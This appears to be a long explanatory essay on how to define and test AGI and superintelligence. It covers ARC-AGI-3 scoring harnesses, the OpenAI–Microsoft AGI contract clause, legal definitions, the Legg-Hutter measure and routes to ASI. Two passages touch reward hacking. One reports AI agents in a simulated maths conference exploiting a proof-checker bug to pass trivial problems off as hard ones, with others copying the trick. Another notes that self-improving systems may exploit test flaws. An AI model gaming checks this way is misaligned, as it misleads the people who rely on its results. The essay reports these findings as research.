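With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% however much reasoning ARC Prize allowed, while its score in the standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. The model could evidently work out nearly all the games, and it probably lost most of its points in the standard harness by failing to keep the right notes. Remembering was also cheaper than working things out again, as the best run with the adapter cost about $19,000, against $26,000 for the best standard run.

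People were arguing about which harness is fair before Astra came out. In July 2026 an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the low score to the set-up. According to The Decoder, OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the set-up along with the model, and ARC Prize replied that fair comparisons require a standard set-up. The adapter is fairer for comparing a model with people, because the human players kept their memories between moves, but the standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models.

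Comparing scores from different harnesses is a mistake. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, about eightfold. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's 99.9%, which would make the rise thirteenfold, came from a different set-up from Sol's 7.8%. By November 2026 the leading models of three companies had full or nearly full scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list doesn't give the harness, so these figures can't be compared with the original Astra's 62.7%.

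ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that a full score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and after Astra's near-perfect result it said it was not claiming Astra was AGI. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people learn at work. But ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve them in the standard harness. Failing the test is therefore good evidence that a system isn't AGI by this definition, but passing only rules out one reason to doubt that it is.

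### Reliability and breadth

A model can get a perfect score on a hard benchmark and still make mistakes on easy questions. A day after GPT-6.2 Astra was released, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the model's 100% score on ARC-AGI-3 and users' complaints about its failures.

An average score can also hide whether a model fails the same questions every time. OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on AA-AnalystAgent, which asks questions about real spreadsheets and reports. The model answered 62.5% of them correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Its average accuracy per attempt could have been anywhere from 62.5%, if it failed the remaining questions every time, to 92.5%, if it got each of them right on four attempts out of five. A model with the lower average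 might be easier to work with, because its users could learn which questions not to give it.

In Shane Legg's proposed test for AGI, testers would spend months searching for a system's weak points, including both kinds of failure. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November 2026, so it could not have completed that test by early December.

Breadth is harder to test than reliability. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that people who announce AGI confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. Marcus had already proposed an alternative with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. For a bet about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027, they drew up ten very different tasks. These include following the plot of a new film, learning an unfamiliar video game within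 hours, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and converting mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Other tasks include writing Pulitzer-calibre books and Oscar-calibre screenplays, and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. The AGI Society notes that Marcus and Brundage would take success at eight of the ten as strong evidence for the "G", or generality, in AGI.

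Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence. The pass mark supports him, because a system must do eight of the ten tasks and three of them call for prize-winning work. It would therefore have to do at least one of those three, which hardly any person could. Marcus also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which asks only for the abilities of a well-educated adult. The ten tasks are still useful, but in the opposite way from ARC-AGI-3. A system that passed would almost certainly be general, but one that failed might still match most people.

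### Common errors

Apart from mixing harnesses and taking a model's best performance for its usual one, people often make these mistakes when they judge a claim:

- Giving a model credit for what another model did. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model produced the proof and that Astra's part was to formalise and verify it. The proof is evidence about what OpenAI has built, but not about whether Astra is AGI.
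- Overlooking test questions that the model saw in training. Suppose a test has 100 questions, the model has memorised the answers to 40 of them, and it can solve half of the rest. It will score 70%, though its real ability is 50%. ARC Prize guards against this by reporting top scores only on hidden tasks, as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains.
- Comparing scores on different sets of tasks. OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, but IBTimes UK notes that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113. The leaderboard had excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model had stepped in for Fable.
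- Trusting the first number published. Saved copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra show that five figures changed after publication, according to The Next Web. The rate at which Astra made things up went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%.

### A verdict on GPT-6.2 Astra

GPT-6.2 Astra was one of the strongest public models in early December 2026. The table checks it against four definitions. "Untested" means the published evidence is not enough to decide.

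| Definition | What it would take | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| General intelligence at the "expert" level (Chen and colleagues in *Nature*) | Olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields | The four scholars judged that the leading models had reached this level by early 2026 | Yes |
| ARC Prize's AGI | Learning any skill a person can, as efficiently | 100% on ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize doesn't treat as proof of AGI | Untested |
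| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Gains over earlier models on some kinds of office work | Untested |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI | 100% on all ten abilities | No published score | Untested |

The "yes" is the least demanding of the four verdicts. Chen and colleagues assessed models older than GPT-6.2 Astra, so the verdict assumes that Astra has kept the older models' abilities. That assumption is safe for exam-style problems, but it would not be safe for reliability, which can get worse from one version to the next.

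The original GPT-6 Astra would not meet ARC Prize's definition of AGI, because it fell well short in the standard harness, where ARC Prize thinks an AGI should succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 100% doesn't prove that it meets the definition, since a set of games can't show that a system can learn any skill a person can.

The definition in OpenAI's charter matters most for the company's own claims, but OpenAI has published little that bears on it directly. EconoTimes (2026) noted that OpenAI gave no result for the original Astra on GDPval, the company's test of professional work. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reported a gain of 6.2 percentage points over the earlier model on a successor test, GDPval v2, which uses projects from fields such as consulting, finance and design. But the charter calls for a comparison with people, and most of the economy's work lies outside those fields. The results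 on AA-AnalystAgent also suggest that the model isn't yet reliable enough to work on spreadsheets unsupervised.

The missing psychometric score would probably depend on memory storage, where GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got zero. Newer agents get around this weakness by writing notes and reading them later. In the Stratechery interview, Brockman said that whether a system keeps memories in its weights or on a scratchpad is a detail, so long as it can learn from its user and adapt. An assessor who agreed would test the model with its notes, and could report a quite different score from one who disagreed and tested the same model without them. Either test would be useful, and anyone with access to GPT-6.2 Astra could run it by hand.

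## What to settle when a contract or a law depends on AGI

A contract that depends on AGI can't leave the question open as a debate can, because one side has to know whether it still owes the other money. Three of the four verdicts on GPT-6.2 Astra were "untested", which wouldn't settle a contract. From 2019, the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, its biggest investor, made some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether AGI existed. The companies changed the test more than once, and in April 2026 they appear to have dropped it.

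### From a board vote to a profit threshold

In July 2019 OpenAI needed money for compute but did not want to become a product company, so it announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. The contract became public only in 2026, as a trial exhibit. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (techyes, 2026) quotes its definition of AGI, which is the one in OpenAI's charter with "systems" changed to "a system". The change could matter because a collection of specialised programs might meet the charter's definition but not the contract's.

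OpenAI's nonprofit board had the power to decide when the company had attained AGI. By 2023 OpenAI had written on its website that AGI would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft", according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI’s six-member board will decide when we’ve attained AGI*. The board's six members could therefore have ended Microsoft's claim to OpenAI's most valuable technology by applying a definition that included no test. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that it was unusual for a board to decide something so specific, but he saw no legal obstacle. The argument for giving the board this decision was that it owed its duty to OpenAI's mission and not to investors. Casey pointed out that this duty could bring the board into direct conflict with Microsoft.

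An unpublished 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly added a profit threshold. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion, according to a December 2024 press report based on documents that OpenAI gave investors. Willison (2026) quotes the report in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*.

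This test makes little sense as a measure of intelligence, but it is a reasonable way to protect an investor, because Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could afford to pay it in full. The wording still leaves room for dispute. Fletcher and Vu Khan describe the test as requiring $100 billion to be generated, whereas the reported text requires only the ability to generate it.

The threshold may also have been rising. At the 2026 trial, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, confirmed figures from a January 2023 memo, which projected a $92 billion return on the company's $13 billion investment. GeekWire reports that a footnote provided for a 20% annual increase from 2025, which would take $92 billion to about $191 billion in four years. If the definition of AGI was tied to what investors were due, it would have become harder to meet every year for reasons unrelated to AI.

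### The expert panel and the 2026 amendment

In October 2025 the two companies signed a new agreement. OpenAI would still decide when to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would now have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). Revenue sharing would continue until the panel did so (Microsoft, 2025). Six months later the companies amended the agreement again. The table compares the terms they announced.

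| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Until 2032, including models built after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Until 2032; not exclusive |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or until 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Until 2030, with a cap on the total |
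| Selling access to OpenAI's models through other cloud companies | Largely barred until AGI | Allowed |

Under the October terms, OpenAI stood to gain if the expert panel confirmed AGI, and Microsoft stood to gain if it didn't. The panel kept OpenAI from ending its payments just by announcing AGI. But the announcement of the terms did not say who would choose the experts, what evidence they would see or how long they could take. If the payments came to $6 billion a year (an invented figure), each month of deliberation would bring Microsoft another $500 million. Fletcher and Vu Khan warn that a threshold of this kind can reward postponement and vagueness about what a system can do, even when the technology stays the same.

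The announcement also did not include the definition the panel would apply. The 2025 restructuring removed the caps on Microsoft's returns, according to GeekWire, so a test based on the "maximum" profits due to investors would no longer have had a maximum to refer to. In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged, but they did not state it (OpenAI, 2026). Sam Altman had publicly called AGI "not a super useful term", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin*.

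The April 2026 announcement does not mention AGI. Microsoft (2026) says that OpenAI's payments will continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that it is gone. This is clearly right for the payments and the main licence, since both now end on fixed dates. The announcement gives no new terms for research methods, so the old condition could in principle still apply to them.

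Greg Brockman's talk of an "AGI era" in September 2026 therefore had no visible contractual effect. It would not have met the October 2025 terms either, because he was giving a personal opinion, and those terms required OpenAI to declare AGI and the panel to agree. The same remark would have caused more difficulty in 2023, when Brockman chaired the board that had the power to decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

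### What *Musk v. OpenAI* left undecided

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, asked a court to rule on the question. Fletcher and Vu Khan report that one of his filings claimed GPT-4 and two of its variants were already a form of AGI. If GPT-4 was AGI, Microsoft's licence should not have covered it. Hendrycks and colleagues later scored the model at only 27%. Observer's *The Real Stakes Behind Elon Musk’s Showdown with Sam Altman* (2026) lists a finding on whether OpenAI's models were approaching AGI among Musk's demands, along with more than $150 billion in damages. It adds that the April amendment, signed as the trial began, weakened his related claim that the court should void the Microsoft agreements.

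The trial was about whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jurors that "this isn’t a technical case" and barred both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail, according to the technology news site The Information. In May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to side with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that Musk plans to appeal. The verdict doesn't establish a legal definition of AGI, and the case contributed to the subject mainly by making the 2019 contract public.

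### Definitions in laws, bills and a call for a ban

Legislators have used the terms in different ways. The US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 orders the Pentagon to set up a steering committee to study, among other things, technologies that could lead to AGI. A loose definition does little harm in this case, because nobody loses a right or pays a fine if the committee changes its mind about what counts as AGI.

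The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a September 2025 Senate bill sponsored by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, needs more precision because it would make developers submit advanced systems for government testing. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods in open-ended settings, can match or exceed people across most domains or tasks, and might be able to change itself in ways that escape human control. Apart from the last condition, this is close to what most researchers call AGI.

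The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, uses the word for something much more capable: systems that would "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among its first signatories. An AI that matched a typical office worker at most tasks could meet the bill's second condition and still be far below the Statement's threshold. President Trump's order to rename AI adds a third meaning in federal documents.

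The Statement is a short public appeal and leaves the drafting to others. A ban on development has to apply before the system exists, but nobody can check whether a system outperforms all humans until somebody has built it. Legislators would need to base the ban on a sign they can observe earlier.

Some laws set their thresholds by training compute. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets a lower threshold of 10^25 for its strictest duties on general-purpose models. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, and an inspector can check it afterwards. But compute is only a rough guide to ability. If better methods let a developer get the same results with a tenth of the compute, a model that would have needed 3 × 10^26 operations needs only 3 × 10^25, and the Californian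 law no longer covers it even though it is just as capable.

### Three tests of one imagined system

Suppose a lab builds a system that could fill 90% of office jobs. The lab uses it mainly for its own work and makes only $2 billion a year in profit from selling access. Whether the system counts as AGI under a contract depends on the contract's definition.

If the contract requires $100 billion in actual profits, the test would not be met for the next 50 years, but it could be met today if the contract requires only the ability to earn that much. If the office jobs in question pay $5 trillion a year, a profit equal to 2% of that would reach $100 billion in one year. In court, one party would rely on its accounts and the other on a forecast. Actual profit is easier to verify, but the lab can affect it by changing its prices or keeping the system to itself.

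A benchmark is quicker to apply, but it has to measure the right thing. The imagined system might do badly at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 and still do the accounts of a large company. A test of office tasks would fit better, though the contract would have to specify the harness, the number of attempts, who runs the test and how they keep the questions secret. The contract would also need a rule for replacing the test, since a licence like Microsoft's runs for years and the best models nearly solved ARC-AGI-3 within months.

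If the contract gives it access, an expert panel can examine the system itself, including a version the lab hasn't released, but the panel still needs a precise question. The charter's phrase "most economically valuable work" doesn't specify whether to measure work by pay or by hours. In the earlier invented economy, office work earns 60% of all pay but takes up 45% of working hours. A system that could do 90% of office work and nothing else could do 54% of all work measured by pay (0.9 × 0.6) but about 41% measured by hours (0.9 × 0.45). Two experts who agreed on every fact about the system could therefore disagree about whether it meets the charter's definition.

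Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has proposed an "Economic Turing Test" that avoids this ambiguity. As Fletcher and Vu Khan describe it, an AI agent passes for a particular job if an employer decides to hire it without knowing it is an AI. Mann would count AI as transformative once it passes for half of all jobs, weighted by money. The imagined system would probably qualify at 54%, even though it earns little, but the test would require a great many trial hires.

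A more specific milestone than AGI also helps only if the parties define it in advance. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, want to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, but they plan to "define what that means" when they get there, according to The Decoder. That may be acceptable for a research goal, but in a contract it would let one party set the test after seeing the result.

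Aguilera Briones proposes finding out who has that kind of control by asking who wrote a definition, who profits from it, who certifies that a system meets it, who checks this from outside and who may revise it. A definition is less suitable as a public standard if its author has a stake in it, though that doesn't make it false. In the original OpenAI clause, the definition came from the company's own charter and its own board certified the result. The 2025 panel added an outside check but left OpenAI to decide whether to declare AGI. If OpenAI had preferred to keep the partnership as it was, it could have made no declaration, and nothing in the announced terms let Microsoft or anyone else put the question to the panel.

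In 2026 the companies chose fixed dates, which avoid these problems for payments and licences. But OpenAI originally wanted to keep AGI out of a commercial licence, and with fixed dates the contract no longer does that. If OpenAI builds AGI in 2028, Microsoft can use it until 2032.

A law meant to prevent harm can't rely on dates in the same way, because nobody knows when a dangerous system will appear. The EU's AI Act instead presumes that a model above the compute threshold has "high-impact capabilities", but lets the developer argue that it doesn't. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, including after a warning from a panel of scientists. The imagined office worker could therefore come under the Act's strictest duties even if its developer trained it cheaply and earned almost nothing from it.

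## How to tell superintelligence from AGI

The Senate bill and the Statement on Superintelligence set very different thresholds for superintelligence. Much of the confusion about the term comes from mixing up how many kinds of tasks a system can attempt with how well it does them. AlphaGo, which beat the best Go players, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are each superhuman in only one domain, so neither counts as a superintelligence.

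AGI combines breadth with roughly human skill, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) combines the same breadth with skill far above that. No special threshold separates the two, since "the human level is an arbitrary point," as Ben Goertzel told Musser. AI abilities are uneven, so a system whose weakest abilities had only just reached the human level would already be superhuman at many other things. The first AGI will therefore look like a superintelligence to anyone who tests it only on what it does best.

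### Definitions from Good to Google DeepMind

Good compared the ultraintelligent machine with individuals, so a machine could far surpass every person at every intellectual activity and still get less done than a university, where thousands of people work at once.

Good inferred from the definition that such a machine could design better machines, but some later writers make this ability part of the definition. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds the best human brains in virtually all domains, and reserve "ultraintelligence" for AI that can also improve its own architecture. They complain that the literature often uses these two terms and "AGI" interchangeably.

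The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the word "superintelligence" with a 2014 book of that name. Bostrom's general definition is close to Good's, but the book also describes three forms that superintelligence could take:

- Speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A simulated engineer running 1,000 times faster than the original would get through nearly three years of thinking in a day.
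- Collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing organisation. An example would be a million AI systems, each no better than a good scientist, that divided up the study of every known disease.
- Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much cleverer. The gap between people and chimpanzees gives some idea of it, since a million chimpanzees with a thousand years to spare could not work out general relativity.

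Developers could in principle get speed or collective superintelligence from human-level AI just by running it faster or making more copies. Quality superintelligence would need a better mind. Bostrom thought any of the three could eventually build the other two.

*From AGI to ASI*, by Google DeepMind researchers including Shane Legg, sets a much higher bar than Good did. An ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. It must also be faster than they are, perhaps by a factor of ten or more, and meet both requirements in virtually every domain of human activity. For example, if 30,000 experts spent ten years on a problem, or 300,000 person-years in total, an ASI ten times as fast would have to do better in about a year.

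The researchers fix the date of the technology because better tools make people more capable, which would otherwise keep raising the human standard. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by building their own ASI and asking it for the answer. Experts who start with 2010 technology can't do that in ten years. The researchers also considered calling a system an ASI once a large group of people could add nothing to its results. They decided against this partly because people who work with powerful AI could keep contributing for a long time, which might set the bar much higher.

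Nobody could run DeepMind's comparison as a real test, as the researchers admit, but it helps in judging how significant an AI achievement is. For example, in 2026 OpenAI used AI to generate hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, many of them in a form that a computer can check. Even if no group of mathematicians could have done the same in ten years, the achievement would be limited to one domain.

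The same achievement can also count as evidence of AGI for one speaker and ASI for another. Hassabis's "Einstein Test", in which a system must rediscover general relativity, is a test for AGI, but the DeepMind paper *From AGI to ASI* presents an earlier version of it as a test for ASI. The labels differ because the paper compares AGI with the median person, a much lower standard than Hassabis's.

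### The Legg-Hutter measure

Legg and Marcus Hutter, who also contributed to *From AGI to ASI*, had earlier tried to place every possible agent on one scale. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = the sum, over every environment μ in E, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

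- π (pi) is the agent: a program, an animal, a person or anything else that chooses actions in response to what it observes.
- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle, which answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
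- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity because a short loop can print it. A random string of the same length almost certainly has a very high one.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

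The weights follow Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation of the evidence is best. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. The expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although Legg and Hutter give a more complicated formula that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58.

Suppose that only two environments exist. One rewards the agent for alternating between two buttons, and its shortest description takes 3 bits. The other is chess, which takes 10 bits. (These lengths are invented, and real ones would be much greater.) The weights are 2^(−3) = 0.125 and 2^(−10), or about 0.001. A chess program that earns the full reward at chess but none from the buttons scores about 0.001. A simple learning program that earns 0.9 from the buttons and 0.1 at chess scores about 0.113 (0.9 × 0.125 + 0.1 × 0.001). The learner scores over 100 times higher even though it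 plays chess badly. Legg and Hutter rank a basic learning program above IBM's Deep Blue for the same reason, since Deep Blue played chess superbly but would have been useless if someone had changed the rules.

At the top of the scale is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with what it has seen, favours the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. *From AGI to ASI* uses the scale to argue that intelligence is a continuum that extends well beyond people, and that AGI and ASI therefore don't need exact thresholds. It doesn't use the formula to score real systems.

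No computer can calculate the score exactly. Finding K means finding the shortest program that produces a given description, but some candidate programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them. The sum also has infinitely many terms. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can keep getting closer to the exact score without ever reaching it.

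Another problem is that K depends on the language the programs are written in, or "reference machine". In the two-environment case, a language with the rules of chess built in might describe chess in 3 bits and the buttons in 10. The chess program would then score 0.125 and the learner only about 0.013, which reverses their ranking. Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple reference machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI scores close to the minimum on some machines, and that any computable way of behaving can score close to the maximum on a machine chosen to suit it. These machines are contrived. One gives a high weight to an environment where any departure from a fixed routine leads to zero reward for ever. Leike and Hutter nevertheless concluded that the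 measure is "entirely subjective", because nobody had found a natural machine to replace them.

The weights also make an agent's score depend almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that, as *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out. This makes the measure a poor way to compare superintelligent systems, which would probably all do well on simple tasks and differ on hard ones.

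In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) object to Occam's razor itself, saying they know of no serious reason to believe that simple environments are more likely to be real than complex ones. The weights can't all be equal, since equal weights on infinitely many environments would add up to infinity, but this doesn't explain why the weight should halve with each bit.

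*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) offers a related test that people can actually run. The test-taker has to continue a sequence that the examiner generated from a rule, so the examiner can check answers even to questions that no existing system can solve. A question's difficulty depends on the length of the rule and the number of steps it takes to run, so an estimate can be calculated. The reference machine is a small language model, so ideas familiar in human culture count as simple.

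A question is valid only if no similarly simple rule gives a different answer. The sequence a, b, b, c, c fails this check because the next letter is c if the nth letter appears n times, but d if every letter after a appears twice. Hernández-Orallo gave the test to twelve language models, and their results fell as the calculated difficulty rose (a rank correlation of −0.79). The test could also produce valid questions across a range of about 190 bits beyond the strongest model's level. It is a promising way to measure ability above the human level, though it measures only one kind. Legg and Hutter criticised a 1998 version because the test-taker only has to spot patterns, not act on its surroundings.

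### Why AI might not stop at the human level

Many researchers expect AI to pass the human level soon after reaching it, because a digital mind has advantages that a brain can't acquire. Developers can copy an AI system along with everything it has learned on the job, and can pause and restart the copies. Faster chips make the system think faster, and current models can already read several books in seconds. An AI system can also memorise large parts of the internet. Copies can share their experience directly, including the changes that learning makes to their weights, whereas people have to put what they know into words, which others may misunderstand.

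All these advantages grow with compute. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, grows about tenfold a year. Better chips contribute a factor of 1.5, higher spending 2.5 and better algorithms 3, which multiply to 11.25. If that growth continued, a lab that could run 1,000 copies of an AGI could run 100,000 two years later by using all the added effective compute for copies.

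Suppose a lab runs 30,000 copies at ten times human speed. In a year they do 300,000 person-years of work, as much as the 30,000 experts in DeepMind's comparison do in ten years. But to beat the experts, the copies would have to be about as skilled and work together at least as well. An AGI at the level of the median person doesn't meet the first condition, since 30,000 people of average ability and training can't replace 30,000 engineers. Copies of one model also share its blind spots.

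Brains may have advantages too. They may use energy more efficiently because they don't have to turn everything into digital signals. Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, argues that people form deep, abstract ideas because they can communicate so little at a time, and that machines without this constraint may never need to form them. The DeepMind researchers leave that question open, but think it unlikely that AI will level off near human intelligence, at least if groups of AI systems count.

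### Four routes and what could slow them

*From AGI to ASI* describes four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which could all be under way at once and reinforce each other.

Scaling means using more compute, more data and larger models. It is the only route with a track record that forecasters can extrapolate, because the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. There may not be enough money, chips and energy to sustain that growth, and high-quality human text may run out before 2030. Developers can train models on data that other models generate, but doing this naively can make the new models worse. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, but the rules of chess determine who won each game, and most research has no equivalent rules for judging results.

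New methods, such as systems that keep learning as they work or chips built more like neurons, could allow further progress if scaling stalls. But nobody can forecast such breakthroughs. A better method might also show its value only at large scale, after someone had paid to run it on hardware designed for existing methods. New ideas tend to take more effort to find as a field matures.

Large groups of AI agents might achieve together what none could alone, as companies and research institutes do. This route leads most directly to Bostrom's collective superintelligence and might work even if individual systems never got much beyond human level. But larger groups spend more of their effort on coordination, and some problems are hard to divide. Bad ideas can also spread through a group as fast as good ones. In an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues, AI agents at a simulated mathematics conference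 tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

Recursive improvement means that AI systems help build better AI systems. They might write better code, design better chips, produce better training data, or find more efficient ways to divide up work. Experiments and chip factories would still take time, and somebody would have to check that each new system was better than the last. Checking gets harder once AI is more capable than the people who grade it, and a system under strong pressure to score well may exploit flaws in the test. Whether the process would speed up or fade out also depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

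Two other obstacles could affect several routes. First, AI trained on human ideas might be unable to form fundamentally new ones. For example, a model that learned only from texts written before Newton might never arrive at quantum mechanics. This "abstraction barrier" would be a bigger problem for quality superintelligence than for the speed or collective kind. Second, governments or companies could deliberately slow development. The DeepMind researchers leave open how serious each obstacle would be.

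### What superintelligence could not do

An ASI would not know everything or be able to do everything. It could not send signals faster than light or compute without energy. It would have to wait for experiments that it could not simulate accurately, such as those on living organisms, and building things would still take time and materials. It could predict the weather only as far ahead as its limited measurements allowed. Some mathematical questions have no answer that any program can find.

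Such limits rarely settle practical questions. Guaranteeing perfect play at chess would take a search too large even for very advanced computers, but existing programs beat every human player without such a search. Similarly, the limits don't show whether an ASI could cure ageing.

Missing data can be a more practical obstacle. Suppose that 67 of 100 people answer a survey, close to the response rate of the main US employment survey in July 2025, and that 40 of those 67 say yes. The true share could be anywhere from 40% to 73%, depending on the 33 who didn't answer. Asking ten times as many people doesn't narrow the range if the response rate stays the same. Narrowing it takes a different kind of data, or an assumption about the people who didn't answer. Medicine has a similar problem, because nobody can observe how a patient who received one treatment would have done on another. Dominitz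 and Manski see no sign that current AI methods will deal with missing data better than people do. A superintelligence might think of better data to collect, but it could not recover the missing answers by reasoning alone.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Talk of raising intelligence assumes that intelligence is a single quantity. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in 2017 that it has many dimensions, so it makes little sense to call a machine "smarter than humans". *From AGI to ASI* accepts part of this argument, since two agents with similar Legg-Hutter scores could be good at almost entirely different tasks.

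One reply from psychology is that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Arthur Jensen described intelligence as a general factor behind all of them. Machines don't have to follow this pattern. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. There is some evidence that abilities rise together in current models. Their results on Hernández-Orallo's sequences correlated at +0.76 with an index of general capability from the research organisation Epoch AI, although the sample was only twelve models.

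*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes another single measure and defends it differently. It argues that the measure captures intelligence if intelligence is a natural kind, and otherwise still captures a real quantity that helps to explain things. This is a fair defence of having a measure, but it doesn't show that a system with a higher score would be better at everything.

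A more direct reply to Kelly is that the main definitions of superintelligence don't need intelligence to be a single quantity. Suppose a person scores 5 on each of three abilities. Whether a system that scores 9, 9 and 2 is more intelligent depends on how much weight each ability gets, but a system that scores 9 on all three is ahead whatever the weights. Bostrom, Good and the DeepMind researchers all require superiority in all or nearly all abilities. Kelly's objection therefore doesn't make superintelligence meaningless, but it does affect how AI might get there. If abilities improve separately, a system could become superhuman at writing code without getting better at choosing which experiments to run, and its weakest skill could hold back the research meant to improve it.

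## How to work out what automating research would do to its speed

To estimate the speed-up, you need to know how many researchers AI could add, which parts of the work AI could do, and how long the other parts would still take. Knowing how clever AI is and how many copies a lab can run isn't enough if one weak skill can hold back research.

### Why research differs from other work

Unlike an hour of call-centre work, a new method can help everyone who adopts it, but the researchers who find such methods are scarce and slow to train. In 2009 the economist Ben Jones found that inventors were getting older by the time of their first patent and that research teams were getting larger. He argued that people have to learn more and more before they can add anything new. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026),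 in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

Meanwhile, the amount of research needed for each further improvement keeps rising. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split a field's rate of progress into two factors:

rate of progress = research productivity × number of researchers

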